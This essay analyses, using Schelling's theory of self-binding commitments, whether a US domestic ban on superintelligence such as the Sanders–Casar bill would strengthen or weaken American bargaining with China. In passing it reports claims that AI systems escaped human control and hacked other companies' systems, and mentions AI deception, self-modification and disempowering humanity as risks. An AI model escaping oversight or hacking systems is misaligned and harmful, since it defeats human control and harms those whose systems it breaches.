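# Self-binding commitments as a source of bargaining power in AI negotiations

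## Schelling's argument and the AI laws it is applied to

A self-binding commitment is a step by which a negotiator removes one of his own options, or makes it worse for himself, so that others expect him not to take it. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that such a step can strengthen a negotiator's position, because someone who visibly cannot give way may get better terms than someone who can. The argument now bears on artificial intelligence because some American legislators want to outlaw the development of superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at most kinds of thinking, in the United States whether or not China follows. Such a law is a domestic ban, meaning that it forbids developing some class of AI inside the country regardless of what other countries do.

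A domestic ban on superintelligence might strengthen the American position in talks with China, or it might give away a bargaining chip, meaning a programme that a state continues so that it can trade it for something. Congress could avoid this choice by passing a conditional law, whose restraint or penalty depends on what China does. As of December 2026 the United States has not enacted a ban, so the evidence has to come from theory, other laws and the history of arms control.

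### The bargaining range and the house sale

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) studies the part of a negotiation in which more for one side means less for the other, as when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a one-lane road and one has to back up. It leaves aside the part in which both sides look for mutual improvements.

Each side has a reservation point, the worst deal it would still accept. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, and it lies between the two reservation points. The range does not determine which deal the parties will reach. At any price within it, at least one side would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other side knows this. The outcome therefore depends on expectations, with one side making the final concession because it believes the other will not.

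Schelling's main example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer would like to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, since the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. His gain from buying now looks like this:

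| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | –$2,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | –$5,000 |

Above $16,000 the buyer is better off walking away, so his reservation point has moved. If the seller's own lowest price is $14,000 (Schelling gives no figure), the range has shrunk from $14,000–$20,000 to $14,000–$16,000. The buyer offers $16,000 and the seller can take it or leave it. If the buyer paid slightly more than $16,000, he would still gain almost $4,000 before the forfeit, so the forfeit has to be at least that large. With a forfeit of only $3,000, he would still be willing to pay up to $17,000.

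The buyer never pays the $5,000 if the tactic works. Schelling compares the bet with a cruder method. A buyer who likes the house because it is near his business could move the business, so that the house would truly be worth only $16,000 to him. This would convince the seller just as well, but the buyer would gain nothing, because he would destroy $4,000 of value to save $4,000 on the price. The bet is an example of tying hands, where a negotiator is penalized only if he goes back on his stated course. A law that halts real work is partly like moving the business, since it causes some loss as soon as it takes effect.

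Schelling himself points out a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Such a contract moves the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. When a statute binds the negotiator, the legislature is the body that can release them.

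### The executive under legislative authority

Schelling applies the same reasoning to governments. When the United States negotiates over tariffs or the use of American aid by another country, an executive that is free to make the best deal it can may be unable to hold any position, because its partners believe it would rather concede than see the talks end. But if the executive negotiates under authority from Congress, the law constrains its position, and Congress evidently will not reconvene in time to change that law, then the executive has "a firm position that is visible to its negotiating partners".

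Schelling gives related cases in which somebody deliberately reduces a negotiator's authority. A board of directors authorises an agent to buy at $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 stir up their members until accepting less would cost them their own positions. Such examples lead him to several conditions that limit what the tactic can do.

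The other side has to see the commitment and understand it. A buyer who makes his bet in secret gives up flexibility and gains nothing in return. The commitment also has to be hard to undo, which is difficult to arrange and to judge. Schelling remarks that neither party may know quite how strong a given commitment is. The word "evident" is important in his passage on Congress, because a law does little to change a foreign government's expectations if that government thinks Congress might amend it next month.

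Both sides can try to bind themselves. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, so whoever first says them with an offer wins. But if the parties negotiate by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, leaving both committed to incompatible positions. Two legislatures that passed conflicting mandates would be deadlocked in the same way.

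Schelling writes that a democratic government's ability to get itself tied by public opinion may differ from a totalitarian government's, but he does not say which has the advantage.

Finally, a party can commit to demanding more than the other side is able to give. If the seller's lowest price were $17,500, the parties would have had a $2,500 range in which to make a deal, and the bet at $16,000 would eliminate it. Both would then want to undo the commitment, but they would disagree about how, because each way of undoing it leads to a different price.

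### Threats and promises

The buyer's bet fixes one side's position in advance. Threats and promises are also commitments, but they commit one side to what it will do in response to the other, or once the other has done its part.

Some threats only describe what the threatener already has an incentive to do. A country that announces it will fight if attacked may be making this kind of threat. Schelling is more interested in threats of acts that the threatener would have no reason to carry out, either before or after the event, because they would hurt both parties. Examples are massive retaliation against a small encroachment and a long strike over a few cents. Such a threat needs a commitment behind it, because the other side can see that the threatener would rather back down once the threat has failed. Schelling also advises tying the threat to overt acts with objective limits and leaving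 little room for discretion, because a loophole that the threatened party can see weakens the threat.

A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and an agreement requires one whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which allows the company to borrow money or sign a contract, even though it sounds like a burden. The person who receives a promise may waive it, whereas the buyer's bet is useful only if the seller cannot cancel it.

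Schelling shows why promises matter with a two-player game with the structure now known as the prisoner's dilemma. Both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating, yet each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If one player goes first and shows restraint, the other cheats. Restraint becomes possible if the second player can bind himself beforehand not to cheat. If they move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises. In a variant of the game, one player needs both a threat and a promise. He must commit himself to punish the other's cheating, even though doing so leaves him worse off, and not to exploit the other's restraint.

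Schelling's essay describes one case where the side that commits first wins and another where the side that shows restraint first loses. Which case is closer to an AI race depends on what each side stands to gain from racing.

In the essay, Schelling also advises parties who cannot make large promises credible. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they divide the sum into small consecutive gifts, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. When one side cannot directly observe the other's performance, the two sides may have to base the bargain on something they can observe. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

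### What a law can bind

A law can stop a negotiator from accepting poor terms. For example, Congress might forbid the president to conclude an AI agreement that lacks inspections. Like Schelling's examples of the buyer's bet and the executive under legislative authority, such a law changes the state's reservation point, the worst terms it would accept.

A law can instead prohibit the state from doing what its rival fears. A domestic ban on superintelligence is such a law, assuming the rival fears an American superintelligence. The ban leaves the president free to accept good or bad terms on everything else.

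A law can also commit the state to a particular response to the rival's conduct. It might bring a restraint into force once the rival adopts a matching one, or restore a penalty if the rival breaks its word. Such laws are threats or promises written into statute, and some would be both.

One statute could do all of these things, but each needs its own argument, because Schelling's passage on Congress concerns only the freedom to accept poor terms. The dispute over a domestic ban is about whether his conclusion also applies to a state that gives up the act the other side fears.

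### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most sweeping proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

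*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying either. Individuals who violate the ban or the accompanying pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

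The prohibition also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, any one of six "precursor" characteristics would make a system illegal, and people could be criminally liable for reckless as well as intentional violations. One characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason notes that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research, and concludes that the bill would make current frontier systems illegal. If that reading is right, the bill would stop work that American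 companies are doing now, as well as forswear a technology that nobody has yet built, and the sacrifice would be immediate.

A separate pause would cover advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

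Schelling thought that firm commitments usually rest on a principle, because a numerical scale offers few natural stopping places apart from round numbers. The pause uses a round number and the ban rests on a principle, but phrases in the ban such as "greatly accelerate" leave room for argument about whether anyone has broken it. Schelling warned that an opponent can undo a commitment if its audience cannot tell compliance from violation.

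The bill's provisions on other countries and on expiry matter for bargaining with China. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, and it would require the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements. In the sponsors' summary, neither the ban nor the pause depends on the outcome of these negotiations. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the ban as permanent, and a domestic event ends the pause.

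Some critics object to this. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, opposes the bill because it is a "permanent, unilateral ban". Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, resist a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. In the remarks that Roll Call quotes, he responded on safety grounds, saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. He did not argue there that stopping first would strengthen America's bargaining position.

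Sanders tried a different design in an earlier bill, introduced in March 2026. It would impose a moratorium on new data centers until Congress enacts legislation protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium continues unless the later law "expressly terminates" it. The clause is meant to make the moratorium harder to undo, at least by accident. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, so this part does depend on what other states do.

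The superintelligence bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) reported in September, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Donald Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could still veto it.

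### Narrower proposals

Casar has meanwhile taken up a narrower goal. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published an estimate that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and had attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Casar then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He described a restraint that would last until people have better control of the situation, not a permanent ban. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to his bill with Sanders. Reason observes that this bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines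 it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

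Little in Amodei's plan is a commitment in Schelling's sense. A power to block training adds to the US government's options, and a foreign government would have to guess whether the US meant to use it. The mandatory wait comes closer to a commitment because it would slow American companies by law, though only by a few months at each step.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, and AI was at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That same week Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence.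 Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

The meeting's outcome was more modest, with Washington announcing a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account included keeping AI always under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions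 made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

None of these accounts mentions a limit on developing AI. The two governments have a forum for negotiating one, but the president who would negotiate describes AI as a race his country is winning. In Schelling's argument, Congress binds an executive that might otherwise concede too much to a foreign government, whereas a Congress that passed a domestic ban in 2027 would be binding an executive that wants to keep developing AI.

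## The case that a domestic ban strengthens the negotiator

Some advocates want the United States to outlaw superintelligence before it reaches any agreement with China. Nearly all defend the ban on grounds of safety or national self-interest, and few discuss how it would affect the American position in talks. Combined with Schelling's essay, though, their reasons yield four arguments that a ban would help: it would make an American promise believable, set a minimum for any treaty, give up only a worthless option, and remove China's reason to race.

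### Who wants to ban first, and why

Sanders and Casar argue for the bill on safety grounds. Stan reported that when Sanders introduced it, he said a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes and not just ease up on the gas. In announcing the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed to recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. The office listed international agreements among the bill's aims but did not argue that a ban would help to obtain them.

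Supporters inside the AI companies give similar reasons. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna plans a narrower ban on self-improving AI, which would last until federal safeguards exist.

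Sanders also wants a treaty. In a May 2026 statement from his Senate office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Xi to make progress towards one that bans superintelligence. In September he cited the nuclear arms agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s as a model, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). That agreement bound both sides at once, so the comparison supports a treaty more than it supports one side stopping first.

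ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, is clearer about the order. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), writes that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it globally, and work with other countries on a verified agreement. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* has a similar sequence, in which countries immediately pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions so that these measures survive geopolitical rivalry. However, the plan calls for a coordinated response and does not ask one country to act alone.

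In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, also written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour support unilateral national bans on superintelligence, because they think a system that nobody can control threatens the government that hosts it. But they reject a US-only ban on new data centers as "unilateral disarmament".

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also puts national decisions before an agreement. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), he writes that at least China and the United States must independently decide not to build superintelligence. An international agreement would then assure each that the other was not defecting. He concedes that competition makes it very difficult for any party to stop on its own.

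The MIT professor Max Tegmark relies least on negotiation. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls for each country to adopt national safety standards that would keep companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they can show that they can control it. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Replying to a commenter, he called it "flawed" to think that either country would abstain only because of an agreement with the other. In his view, once both had stopped for their own reasons, they would have an incentive to coordinate and to press other countries to follow.

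Aguirre, Tegmark and ControlAI therefore discuss how national bans and agreements fit together, but none claims that a ban wins better terms. Others who worry about AI safety take a more conventional view of the talks. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the US government must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Anyone who defends banning first has to show that a country can stop and still negotiate from strength.

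### The ban as a promise

Suppose the president offers Xi a deal in which neither country builds superintelligence. Chinese officials have reason to doubt the offer, since several American companies say openly that they are building it and Trump talks of winning the race. If they expect the United States to cheat, they will refuse a deal they would otherwise want. Schelling's remedy is a binding promise, and a statutory ban with severe criminal penalties could serve as one.

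The bill's sponsors already apply this reasoning to companies. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if the technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The sponsors want to replace these promises with a law. A Chinese negotiator could likewise doubt a president's promise if no law backs it.

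A ban would also set up the domestic enforcement that a treaty needs. Miotti expects each member of an agreement to ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on its territory. Keep the Future Human notes that sovereign states could enforce the agreed rules themselves, without a global body. If Congress had already passed the law and staffed a regulator, China would not have to wonder whether Congress would do so after the signing.

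The promise works only if China believes that the law stops the development it bans and that Congress will not soon repeal it. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* objected that either country could adopt safety standards for consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for military purposes. A believable ban would therefore have to cover government laboratories as well as private companies.

Large AI projects are hard to hide. Miotti points out that the biggest data centers use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing, and data centers could keep operating under a ban on superintelligence that allows other AI work. Aguirre suggests that AI chips could produce cryptographic proof of the code,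 data and amount of computation used in a training run, so that an inspector could check compliance with a limit without seeing the model itself.

A domestic ban makes secret work riskier, because staff would be committing a serious crime and any of them could report it. This makes the negotiator's promise more believable. But the ban does not entitle China to proof of compliance, so China would still want inspections before relying on the promise.

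### The ban as a floor

A president who cannot accept a treaty weaker than the American statute can hold out for a strict one, and China knows that pressing him is useless. This argument is the closest of the four to Schelling's point about an executive bound by Congress, though it does not appear in the advocates' writings described above.

A domestic ban does not produce this effect by itself. Imagine a weak treaty that lets countries build superintelligence if they accept inspections, and a strict one that forbids it. Assume also that China obeys whatever treaty it signs. The possible outcomes are these:

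| | Without an American ban | With an American ban |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Both may build, without inspections | Only China may build, without inspections |
| Weak treaty | Both may build, with inspections | Only China may build, with inspections |
| Strict treaty | Neither may build | Neither may build |

Even with the ban in force, the United States does better under the weak treaty than under no treaty, because some inspection of Chinese projects is better than none. The president could therefore still sign a weak treaty. In this respect the ban differs from the house buyer's bet, which makes a poor deal worse than no deal.

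To set a floor on what the president can accept, Congress would have to restrict the agreement itself. It could forbid the president to conclude any agreement that permits what the statute prohibits, or it could keep export controls on AI chips in place until China accepts an equally strict rule. The Sanders–Casar bill only sets a goal for treaties, so a president could pursue it, fail to persuade China and settle for less.

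Even a properly drafted floor helps only if China wants a weaker treaty but would accept the strict one rather than have none. If China never wanted a weaker treaty, the floor rules out a treaty nobody was going to propose. The floor leaves no treaty that both sides would accept if China prefers no treaty to a strict one.

The autumn talks slightly support the idea that a floor would matter, since an agreement as vague as Trump's "joint guardrails" could easily fall short of a ban. But that vagueness also suggests that weak terms would suit Trump, in which case the floor would protect Congress's aims from him at least as much as from China.

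A floor might block modest but useful agreements, such as the new channel for AI incidents. Congress can avoid this by applying the floor only to agreements that set limits on superintelligence, which would leave the president free to agree on incident reports or military uses of AI.

### The worthless option

Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. On this view, a state that bans superintelligence concedes nothing, because it would never have wanted to build it. Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks AI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

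*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that any country that understood the danger of superintelligence would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. As an example of states choosing to leave a technology alone, Aguirre notes that militaries have not created armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could.

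The premise is that building superintelligence would probably destroy or disempower the builder. Many leaders may not accept this, and a leader who does may still gamble because another state's victory might seem just as bad, as a commenter on *The Hopium Wars* pointed out. Tegmark answered a similar objection by saying that even people who fear a permanent dictatorship much more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. They could continue with powerful AI that they can control, and neither side would have an incentive to try to conquer the other. This answer works for someone who agrees that no such plan exists, but some AI developers think they will find one, so the option to build AGI still has value to them.

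Fear of AI can even encourage a state to build it. Another commenter described a government that wants to create a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory and study it before deciding what to demand of its rivals. The more dangerous this government thinks AI is, the more it will spend on building one early, unless it also believes the system would escape.

In a negotiation, an option that is worthless to its owner may still be worth something to the other side. If China believes that Washington regards superintelligence as suicidal, it has no reason to offer concessions to stop Washington from building it. An American threat to build it anyway would be the kind Schelling described, which hurts both parties if carried out, and it would need a commitment to make it credible. But if China believes that Washington sees superintelligence as a prize, it might offer concessions in return for American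 restraint.

The worthless-option argument can therefore persuade only a rival that shares the risk estimate or believes that the banning state holds it. Sharing the estimate may not be enough. If China considered superintelligence deadly and the American government reckless, it would have a strong reason to make concessions in return for American restraint. A ban would change some Chinese minds about what Washington believes, because a government confident of winning the race would be unlikely to outlaw the attempt. But by then China would have that restraint without having made any concessions.

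Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts share the concern. Sanders convened American and Chinese scientists in April 2026, and all four panelists agreed that warnings from figures such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Hinton puts the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. But Sanders organised the event to warn about AI, and its panelists do not set Chinese policy. Leahy and Alfour themselves observe that the Chinese company Alibaba openly pursues superintelligence.

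The systems that lead to superintelligence are valuable even if superintelligence itself is worthless. Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and the AI models already in use. Armies rely on these in war, biologists have made breakthroughs with them, and programmers use them for most software tasks. Leahy and Alfour therefore want restraints on precursors to take effect only once enough countries have joined.

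This distinction counts against parts of the Sanders–Casar bill. The claim that a ban concedes nothing may hold for a system that could disempower humanity, but the bill would also pause all systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. At that level, Aguirre would only require companies to report how much computation they used. His proposed hard cap on training is 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. A pause at the lower figure would stop work with obvious commercial and military value, so its defenders cannot say that the United States would give up nothing.

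### Removing the rival's fear

China may be racing because it fears that the United States will win. Tegmark argues that if Western countries rush to build powerful AI to gain an advantage over China, they virtually guarantee that China will race too. An American ban might then slow China down by removing the threat it was responding to. Leahy and Alfour make a related argument for a verified treaty, under which adversaries could check that the United States is complying and so would not escalate out of fear of an American superintelligence.

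This argument requires that fear is China's main motive for racing. If China would stop if America stopped, but race if America raced, the two countries are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, and an American ban that China can verify could be enough to make China stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would prefer to race whatever America did, so a ban would only assure it of an easier win.

Tegmark has called the AI race a suicide race, in which a country does better to stop even if its rival continues, provided that its own entry would only add to the danger. But he also told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the race was "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in which neither country wants to brake first. He may have meant that governments now mistakenly see it as a prisoner's dilemma, which would fit his remark that American and Chinese leaders have not fully understood the payoffs. If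 so, the Chinese government has to understand the payoffs correctly before an American ban can have the intended effect. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That supports an agreement, but it does not settle what one state should do on its own.

At the panel in April, Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said it was inaccurate to describe the two countries as being in an AI race. According to Axios, he acknowledged a real geopolitical rivalry but described a global race to develop the best model that is also safe and reliable. His account gives some reason to hope that China would respond to reassurance. It also implies that China would keep developing advanced AI even if it did not fear the United States.

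The most serious objection is that a rival may overtake a country that stops first. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the international halt it proposes can succeed without every country's participation, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can detect and deter countries that continue. According to Miotti, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and most of the leading designs come from the American company Nvidia.

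A domestic ban would leave chip controls available. The United States could stop its own companies and still slow China if China kept racing, although it would need cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands. But the controls would make it harder to reassure China, because a government that cannot buy the best chips may conclude that the United States is still trying to win.

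## The case that a domestic ban gives away a bargaining chip

Opponents of a domestic ban mostly warn that it would make the United States lose the AI race with China. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied that it would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" because China would not stop developing advanced AI if the United States did. His statement, *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), adds that a decisive Chinese lead would harm American security and competitiveness without removing the underlying risks. Marcus called the ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind".

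The leverage objection is about what China would give in return for American restraint, and whether it would still give it once Congress had imposed that restraint by law. This is different from the worry that a ban would lose the race. If China was about to give up on superintelligence for its own reasons, an American ban would not lose the race, but Washington might have given away a halt that China would have made concessions to get. If China would refuse every limit on its AI, whatever Washington offered, a ban might lose the race but would not lose leverage, because no deal was possible anyway.

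### A commitment in the wrong direction

Schelling's house buyer uses his bet to commit himself not to concede, so the seller has to lower the price, whereas a domestic ban commits the United States to making a concession. If China fears an American superintelligence, it would want the talks to produce a halt, and the ban gives it one before they begin.

The equivalent in the house sale is a buyer who signs an enforceable contract to pay at least $18,000 and then asks the seller to include the furniture. The seller might have included it to get $18,000, but now he is sure of that price and can keep the furniture. The contract is as visible and firm as the bet, but its firmness helps the seller.

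The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the United States wants to inspect Chinese laboratories, and China would accept inspections in return for an American halt. In this example, which uses invented figures, the halt is a gain of 10 for China and a loss of 3 for the United States, and inspections are a gain of 8 for the United States and a loss of 4 for China. Zero means that both countries continue without a deal.

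| Outcome | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No ban and no deal | 0 | 0 |
| America halts in exchange for inspections | 10 – 4 = 6 | 8 – 3 = 5 |
| America halts by law, without inspections | 10 | –3 |

Before the ban, China gains 6 by accepting the deal and nothing by refusing, so it accepts. After the ban, China already has the 10, and accepting inspections would reduce that to 6, so it refuses. The United States ends up with –3 instead of 5.

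The United States is also worse off under a ban if talks fail, because it has stopped its own work and still cannot see what China is doing. An American president therefore needs inspections more than before the ban and has less to offer China in exchange.

If the United States wants China to halt rather than accept inspections, whether a domestic ban gives away a bargaining chip depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China might have traded its own halt for an American one, but it won't if the United States has already halted without asking for anything in return. In a stag hunt, the United States loses nothing by going first, because China prefers to halt if the United States does, and no bargaining is needed.

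How much bargaining power a domestic ban gives away depends on how much China wants an American halt. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, recalls the two governments' only formal dialogue on AI safety, held in 2024. He says the Americans sent technical experts to explain the risks both countries faced, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. That suggests China wanted chips more than American restraint. But American AI was much weaker in 2024, and the Chinese government may fear it more now.

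McGuire also reports that leading Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Officials who share this view might see an American ban as a sign of weakness and wait for further concessions.

### What China might still pay for

China might still make concessions for a permanent, verified halt, because a later Congress could repeal the ban and a statute alone gives Chinese inspectors no access to American laboratories. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the ban will fail, either because Congress repeals it or because a secret project evades it. With the figures above, the halt is worth only 5 to them. A treaty that made the halt certain would be worth 10, or 6 after subtracting the burden of inspections, so they would sign. They would sign whenever they put the chance of failure above 40%.

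This reply conflicts with the argument that a ban makes an American promise believable. The more China trusts the ban, the less a treaty adds and the less China will concede to get one. The reply also assumes that a treaty is much more reliable than a statute. If Chinese officials thought the treaty had a 20% chance of failing, signing would be worth 4 to them and refusing would still be worth 5.

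The president could also threaten to seek repeal if China refused inspections. If China believed the threat, it would compare 6 with 0 again and accept. But Congress would have to pass the repeal, and China might not believe that legislators who had banned superintelligence because they thought it might kill everyone would legalize it because China had refused inspections.

Trump could more convincingly threaten to seek repeal of the ban if China refused inspections, since he has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. But China might then expect him to seek repeal even if it accepted inspections, so he would also have to promise to leave the ban in place. Schelling describes a game that likewise requires both a threat and a promise.

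If the United States banned AI development at home, it would still have other things to trade, above all access to chips. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, urged him to use American control over the inputs China needs to reach the frontier, and to seek a framework on AI weaponization and runaway risk (Beall 2026). If the Chinese diplomats' complaints in 2024 reflected their government's priorities, relief from export controls might win more concessions than an American halt would.

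Offering China AI chips as a concession is more dangerous after a ban, however. While the United States is still developing AI, it can sell China some chips and try to stay ahead, but once it has stopped, the chips could help China build the systems the United States has given up. A president could safely offer them only in return for strict limits on Chinese development, which China may be less willing to accept than inspections.

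### The shrinking lead

A ban could also reduce American leverage gradually, by letting China catch up. McGuire's article explains why the size of the lead might affect the talks, though it is about export controls and does not discuss a domestic ban. He estimates that China is eight months behind in AI and believes it can close the gap, so it has little reason to accept limits that would prevent this. Much tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. If Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing gap and considered American AI a profound threat to their security, they would probably want a deal that limited it even modestly.

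McGuire thinks the lead would also help enforce the deal, since the United States could use its superior AI to detect cheating and retaliate. A country that stopped first would gradually lose this advantage too.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly says that democracies need an American lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and predicts that talks on AI safety will go best when the lead is large. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because a domestic ban would restrict its work and tighter export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

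If the United States stops work with an eight-month lead and China keeps up its pace, the lead will be gone in about eight months. On the day the ban takes effect, the president can still threaten to resume work from a stronger position. A year later, resuming would mean trying to catch up, and China would have less reason to make concessions to prevent it.

How quickly the American lead shrinks depends on what the law forbids. If it banned only superintelligence, American companies could keep improving their models until they came close to the threshold, and the lead might last that long. The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause today's most advanced work, so the lead would start to shrink at once. The pause is temporary, but a delay of several months matters when the lead is only eight months.

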